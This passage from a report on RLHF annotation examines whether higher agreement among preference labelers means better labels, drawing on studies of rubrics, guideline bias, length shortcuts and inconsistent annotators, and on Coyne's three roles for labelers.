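With or without label noise, the quality of the best picks rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99 percent of the variation without noise and 95 percent with it. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels follow the same pattern but need more comparisons before it becomes clear. Under this formula, returns diminish steeply, and going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would improve quality only about 9 percent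 as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues also found that the reward model got worse when they removed comparisons on which labelers were less confident, even though those comparisons helped it less than the rest. Removing the labelers who agreed least with their peers didn't improve the model either.

### What better guidelines could gain

In the experiments on language-model responses, narrower questions and checklists raised agreement by about 4 to 7 points. If a new guideline raises agreement from 72 to 77 percent only by making labelers more consistent, without changing which response most of them prefer, the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach against single labels rises from between 72 and 83 percent to between 77 and 87 percent.

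Part of any measured improvement would come from the change in test labels alone. If a reward model picks the more popular response on 83 percent of equally contested pairs, its measured accuracy would be about 72 percent with labels collected under the old guideline and 74 percent with labels collected under the new one, even without retraining.

Training on the more consistent labels would help too, but probably less. If all pairs are equally contested, the new guideline would let a developer identify the more popular response with about a third fewer labels, which is like having 50 percent more labels made under the old guideline. In the summarization project, doubling the number of comparisons raised reward-model accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, training on the new labels would raise accuracy by less than 1 point. This crude estimate suggests that a guideline that only reduces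 noise improves the measurement of a reward model more than it improves the model itself.

A guideline can have a much larger effect if it changes which response most labelers choose. For example, a rule that puts correctness ahead of style would reverse some majorities, and the reward model would learn a different standard. Its measured accuracy might not change, because the test labels would also follow the new rule.

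To tell whether a new guideline makes labels more consistent or changes the standard labelers apply, developers could train one reward model on labels from the old guideline and another on labels from the new one, then test both models on test labels from each guideline. If both models score higher on the new guideline's labels, those labels are probably more consistent. If each model scores higher on labels from its own guideline, labelers probably applied different standards under the two guidelines.

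Using the majority label for each test comparison would make the results easier to interpret. Collecting five labels on each of 1,000 test comparisons would cost a modest $2,500 at 50 cents a label, and would also show how disagreement varies across comparisons.

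## Does higher agreement mean better labels?

Higher agreement means better labels only if labelers come to agree on the right answers. A guideline can also raise agreement by giving everyone the same bad rule, and readers can't tell the difference from the agreement rate alone. Low agreement is a clearer sign of wrong labels, at least for comparisons with a correct answer, because when two labelers choose differently, at least one of them is wrong.

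### Agreeing on a shortcut

A guideline can raise agreement while making labels less accurate. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and labelers choose independently. If careful labelers are right 80 percent of the time, two of them agree on 68 percent of comparisons, as calculated earlier. Then a new guideline asks for "complete" answers, and hurried labelers take this to mean long ones. They pick the longer answer 95 percent of the time, regardless of quality, so two of them agree on 90.5 percent of comparisons. But if the longer answer is better in only 60 percent of comparisons, just 59 percent of their labels are correct (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4).

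| | Careful labelers | Hurried labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers agree | 68% | 90.5% |
| A single label is correct | 80% | 59% |
| The majority of three is correct | 90% | 60% |
| The majority of five is correct | 94% | 60% |
| A label is correct when the shorter answer is better | 80% | 5% |

Majority voting removes most of the careful labelers' errors, because each labeler tends to get different pairs wrong. It corrects almost none of the errors from the hurried labelers, who nearly all make the same mistake whenever the shorter answer is better.

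Reward-model accuracy would mislead the developer too. A reward model that always favored the longer answer would match 95 percent of the hurried labelers' choices, while one that was always right would match only 59 percent.

Agreement limits how accurate labels can be, so a guideline that raises agreement also raises that limit. At 90.5 percent agreement, up to about 95 percent of labels could be correct, but the hurried labelers are far less accurate than that.

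Based on the last row of the table, one way to detect the shortcut may be to test labelers on pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better. On 30 such pairs, a careful labeler would get about 24 right and a hurried one only 1 or 2. This test requires someone to suspect the shortcut first and know the correct answers.

Instructions caused a shared error of this kind in *NepPlural* (2026), a benchmark built from Nepali comments about migration. Three language models had to decide which persona each comment expressed. When they had to choose one for every comment, they agreed with each other but scored only 0.47 to 0.49 against human labels, where 1 is a perfect match. All three assigned personas to comments in which people saw none, so their majority vote couldn't correct the error and scored 0.50. When the models could abstain, the majority vote scored 0.74.

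### When a rubric is wrong

A poor rubric can also lead people to the wrong answer. For *RubricBench*, two people experienced in evaluating language models judged 100 pairs of responses under two kinds of rubric, one written by experts and the other by Google's model Gemini. Gemini then judged responses under both kinds.

| Who judged | Correct with expert rubrics | Correct with Gemini's rubrics |
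|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

The people's accuracy fell by 31 points, leaving it not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The rubric also mattered more than who applied it, since Gemini using expert rubrics did much better than people using Gemini's rubrics.

The correct answers don't obviously favor the expert rubrics. They are preference labels from three older datasets, so the rubric writers didn't choose them. The experts also saw only the prompt when they wrote each rubric, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the response they liked.

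The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. The researchers kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- the prompt was complex
- the worse response looked better on the surface, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long
- models that judged the pair made several errors of reasoning

The last two conditions select pairs that are likely to fool a model, and probably a model's rubric too. With no rubric, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly on only 40 percent of the full benchmark, worse than a coin flip. The researchers also tested some of the expert rubrics on other responses to check that they separated good from bad, but they describe no such test for the model-written rubrics. On ordinary prompts, the gap would probably be much smaller than 31 points.

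Individual cases still show how a specific, sensible-looking rubric can reverse a verdict. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The expert rubric rewarded a response that asked for the rate. A model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored a response that assumed 3 percent. Another user wanted code to translate every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The expert rubric required a response to say so, while the model's rubric required particular software libraries and favored a response that falsely claimed to cover every query. Two people who followed either of the model's rubrics exactly would have agreed on the wrong response.

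The two judges' error counts give only rough limits on how often they agreed. With expert rubrics they made 16 errors between them, so they agreed on at least 84 of the 100 pairs. With Gemini's rubrics they made 78, so they could have agreed on anywhere from 22 to all 100.

More detail helped when the criteria were good. A smaller version of Gemini chose correctly 75.4 percent of the time with two randomly selected criteria from each expert rubric, and 85.3 percent of the time with eight. Generating more rubrics automatically left its accuracy at about 57 percent. The best of five automatic methods recovered only 54 percent of the experts' criteria, and most of the criteria it generated matched none of the experts'.

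### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Expert rubrics can also fail to measure what researchers want to measure. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated responses to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses. Its instructions specified an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level for six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness, so the researchers knew which response was supposed to be better.

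For each task, a lawyer saw one response at each level and either compared the three in pairs or scored each one on a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. The researchers then checked how often each method put the responses in the intended order.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.91 | 0.15 |
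| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The comparisons did better by 12.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.7 to 18.6. Pooling had the same effects as in the invented example. Individual comparisons were often wrong, but their errors largely canceled out across lawyers, while the errors in the rubric scores did not. Yang and colleagues note that if a rubric's criteria don't capture the qualities that vary, every lawyer who uses it shares that source of error, so hiring more lawyers won't remove it. When they compared responses from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the results were ties.

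This is weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks. The lawyers who used a rubric scored responses one at a time, so the experiment changed the task as well as the guidance. Many people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a score. A fairer test for this question would have lawyers compare the same pairs with and without a rubric. The rubrics also came from an existing benchmark and were not designed to detect the six qualities that Claude's instructions varied, so better-matched rubrics might have done much better.

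The largest problem is that the response that was supposed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs. Annotators who always picked the longer response, regardless of content, would have beaten every method in the study and agreed with each other every time.

Yang and colleagues tested how much length mattered by replacing the weaker response in a pair with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They had preferred the excellent response 70.3 percent of the time before the change, and preferred it only 43.7 percent of the time afterward. Suppose length helps the excellent response when it is longer exactly as much as it hurts when it is shorter. Then:

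- the contribution of length is (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points
- the original advantage over chance is 70.3 − 50 = 20.3 points
- the share associated with length is 13.3 / 20.3, or about 66 percent

The 95 percent interval for that share is wide, from about 44 to 94 percent. With responses of equal length, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one about 57 percent of the time. That isn't much higher than the 54.2 percent for rubric scores, although length may have influenced those too.

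Favoring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias. A good legal analysis needs space to cover exceptions and competing readings, so the longer rewrites may have been better than the originals. But the results by years of practice give another reason to doubt the intended order. Lawyers with 20 or more years recovered it in only 56 percent of comparisons, while those with three years or less did so in 75 percent. These groups had only seven and three lawyers, so the difference could be chance. It could also mean that experienced lawyers have a different idea of quality from the one in Claude's instructions.

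The study can't show which method produced more agreement because it measured agreement differently for each. A lawyer's comparison matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2 percent of the time. For rubric scores, the researchers report a reliability of 0.442, based on the few responses that several lawyers had scored.

### Training on the comparisons people agree about

Developers could also raise agreement by discarding comparisons that divide people. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using data from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. They built four training sets, each with 2,000 comparisons that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter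 reward model on each set.

The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 random test comparisons, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement data was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The averages were calculated for this report.

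| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Gooding and Mansoor attribute the pattern to the gap in quality between the two summaries. In one pair, all 22 labelers chose the same summary. In another, they split 11 to 11 over two similar summaries of a post about a road trip. People agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and a model trained only on such pairs may learn only the obvious differences. But when people are evenly split, the recorded winner is close to random, so a model can learn little from it.

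Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a range of agreement works better than high agreement alone. But the evidence for deliberately choosing a spread is weak, because the random set had the highest average correlation with the experts and, as the researchers acknowledge, resembled the spread set. They also studied only summaries. The safer conclusion is that keeping only the comparisons people agree about brings no clear benefit, while training only on the most divisive ones does harm.

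The summarization project's researchers had also gained nothing by leaving out less confident labels or labelers with poor agreement, perhaps because any gain in consistency was too small to make up for the lost data. They did filter labels when choosing between reward models, keeping only those confident enough to be expected to match the researchers' own choices 80 percent of the time.

These results show that a dataset's agreement rate can rise without the reward model improving. They don't test guidelines directly, because filtering changes which comparisons the model is trained on, while a guideline changes how those comparisons are labeled.

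### What else labelers learn from a guideline

Labelers can also pick up unintended habits from a guideline. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, found a clear case in a collection of conversations about films, in which trained assistants played a chatbot and asked people about their tastes. The assistants' guidelines were 324 words long, and 20 of those words were forms of "like".

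The assistants used "like" in their first turn in 72 percent of the conversations. When they did, 58 percent of users also used it in their first reply. Hansen and Søgaard then trained a model to find sentences in which users expressed a preference. It scored 79.1 out of 100 on held-out conversations from the same collection. When the researchers replaced "like" with "am out of this world passionate about", the score fell by 5.3 points. On Reddit comments, it was 13.2 points lower than on the original test.

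The guideline explains only part of the Reddit result. Training on data with more varied wording recovered 1.6 points of the 13.2-point drop, so most of the drop probably came from other differences between spoken conversations and Reddit comments. There is stronger evidence that wording influences how people answer. In a separate experiment, people who read a question with "like", "love" or "prefer" tended to use the same verb in their answers.

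The order of instructions also had an effect. In another collection, about booking cinema tickets, people mentioned the film's title first in 75 percent of conversations when the guidelines put it before the city, and in 57 percent when the guidelines put it after.

These studies looked at what people write, but worked examples could have a similar effect on which response people choose. In one of the two examples in HREF's guideline, a one-line answer beats a rambling one. The example is presumably meant to discourage rambling, but labelers could take it to mean that short answers are better in general. They would then agree more often, and test labels collected with the same guideline would contain the same preference. To reduce this risk, developers could include examples in which the longer answer wins, or write two versions of the guideline and check whether the labels differ.

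### Labels with no preference behind them

Annotators sometimes have no real opinion for a guideline to bring out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect real opinions. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had never thought about and gave different answers when asked again.

An extreme example comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' responses. A user wrote "Hello", and the chatbot replied with a greeting and an offer to help. The user rated this exchange three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Across PRISM, people's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases. In PluriHarms, a dataset on how harmful prompts are, ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request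 for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues also removed the most inconsistent people from PluriHarms. In small samples, removing them reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent people rated prompts about 13 points out of 100 more harmful, so the inconsistency didn't simply average out.

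That doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. An annotator who gives every alarming prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who tries to distinguish degrees of harm will sometimes rate similar prompts differently. Consistency and high ratings may therefore go together partly because of how the researchers measured them. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's an open question whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

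Both datasets contain ratings, which may be less stable than comparisons. The researchers accept that people often have a real preference when one response is clearly better. The argument applies best to close pairs and to unfamiliar questions of value.

When two responses are equally good, a detailed guideline can make labelers agree even though they have no preference. Suppose both responses are greetings, and the guideline tells labelers to prefer the shorter one. They'll agree almost perfectly, and the reward model will learn that shorter greetings are better, although nobody wanted shorter greetings. A tie option would record the labelers' indifference more accurately.

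Asking the same people twice won't catch every problem either. One labeler may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each repeats their own answers a month later, but the two are measuring different things. A definition in the guideline can fix this, and the higher agreement then goes with better labels, provided the definition matches what the developer wants to measure.

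### What agreement is worth in different roles

The usual argument for valuing agreement, as James puts it, is that it suggests the guidelines are clear and others could reproduce the judgments. How much that matters depends on what the labelers are meant to do.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, goes beyond the earlier division into descriptive and prescriptive labels by distinguishing three roles for labelers. Under extension, labelers apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. Under evidence, they help the developer learn about facts or about what a community thinks. Under authority, they decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. The examples and basic yes-or-no answers in the table are Coyne's, but the conditions in the first two rows are not.

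| Role | Example | Is agreement between labelers a good check? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Yes, if they also agree with the developer |
| Evidence about facts | Is the stated dose of a medicine correct? | Yes, if they make their errors independently |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | No |
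| Authority | Should the model say who won a disputed election? | No |

Agreement matters most under extension, where labelers apply the developer's policy rather than their own views. Suppose a bank decides that its chatbot must never recommend a particular investment. If a third of the labelers reward such recommendations anyway, the reward model learns the rule imperfectly, and the chatbot gives some customers advice that it withholds from others. The quality of a label therefore depends partly on whether it follows the policy, even if the labeler thinks the policy is foolish.

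Even then, labelers have to agree with the developer, not just with each other. In OpenAI's first campaign, labelers comparing Reddit summaries agreed more often with each other than with the researchers. Coyne classifies all three of OpenAI's early campaigns as extension, and InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In an extension campaign, agreement between labelers and researchers is close to a direct measure of validity, provided the researchers agree among themselves.

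For factual questions, Coyne treats agreement as a sign that people are converging on the truth. That holds only if their errors are independent. Ten labelers who believe the same myth about a medicine will agree on the wrong dose, and a guideline that sends them all to the same outdated website will make shared errors more likely. Checking an answer against a reliable source is more useful than asking another labeler.

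When the aim is to learn what a community thinks, disagreement is part of the answer. If 70 percent of people find a phrase offensive, two randomly chosen members of the community should agree 58 percent of the time. A rate of 90 percent would be a bad sign, because it would mean that the labelers don't represent the community or that they followed the guideline instead of giving their own opinions. Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 campaign as evidence, since its researchers deliberately let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The 63 percent agreement between workers and researchers is therefore less of a failure than it would have been at OpenAI.

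If labelers are treated as having the authority to decide, removing those who disagree would defeat the purpose. Their authority comes from being a representative group, and those who disagree most may belong to minorities the group is supposed to include. Labelers rarely have any claim to such authority. Coyne argues that they would have to be a random or representative sample, and that the developer would probably have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

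A single comparison can involve several of these roles at once, since one response may be more accurate, less polite and closer to company policy than the other. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on each quality, as the Safe RLHF project did for helpfulness and harmlessness, and choosing labelers, instructions and checks to suit each one. Coyne also suspects that agreement is often low partly because instructions don't specify whose standard to apply. InstructGPT's labelers had to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instruction didn't specify whether to judge this by OpenAI's policy, public opinion or their own view. Adding one sentence would settle that, and the developer would then know whether to worry when labelers disagree.
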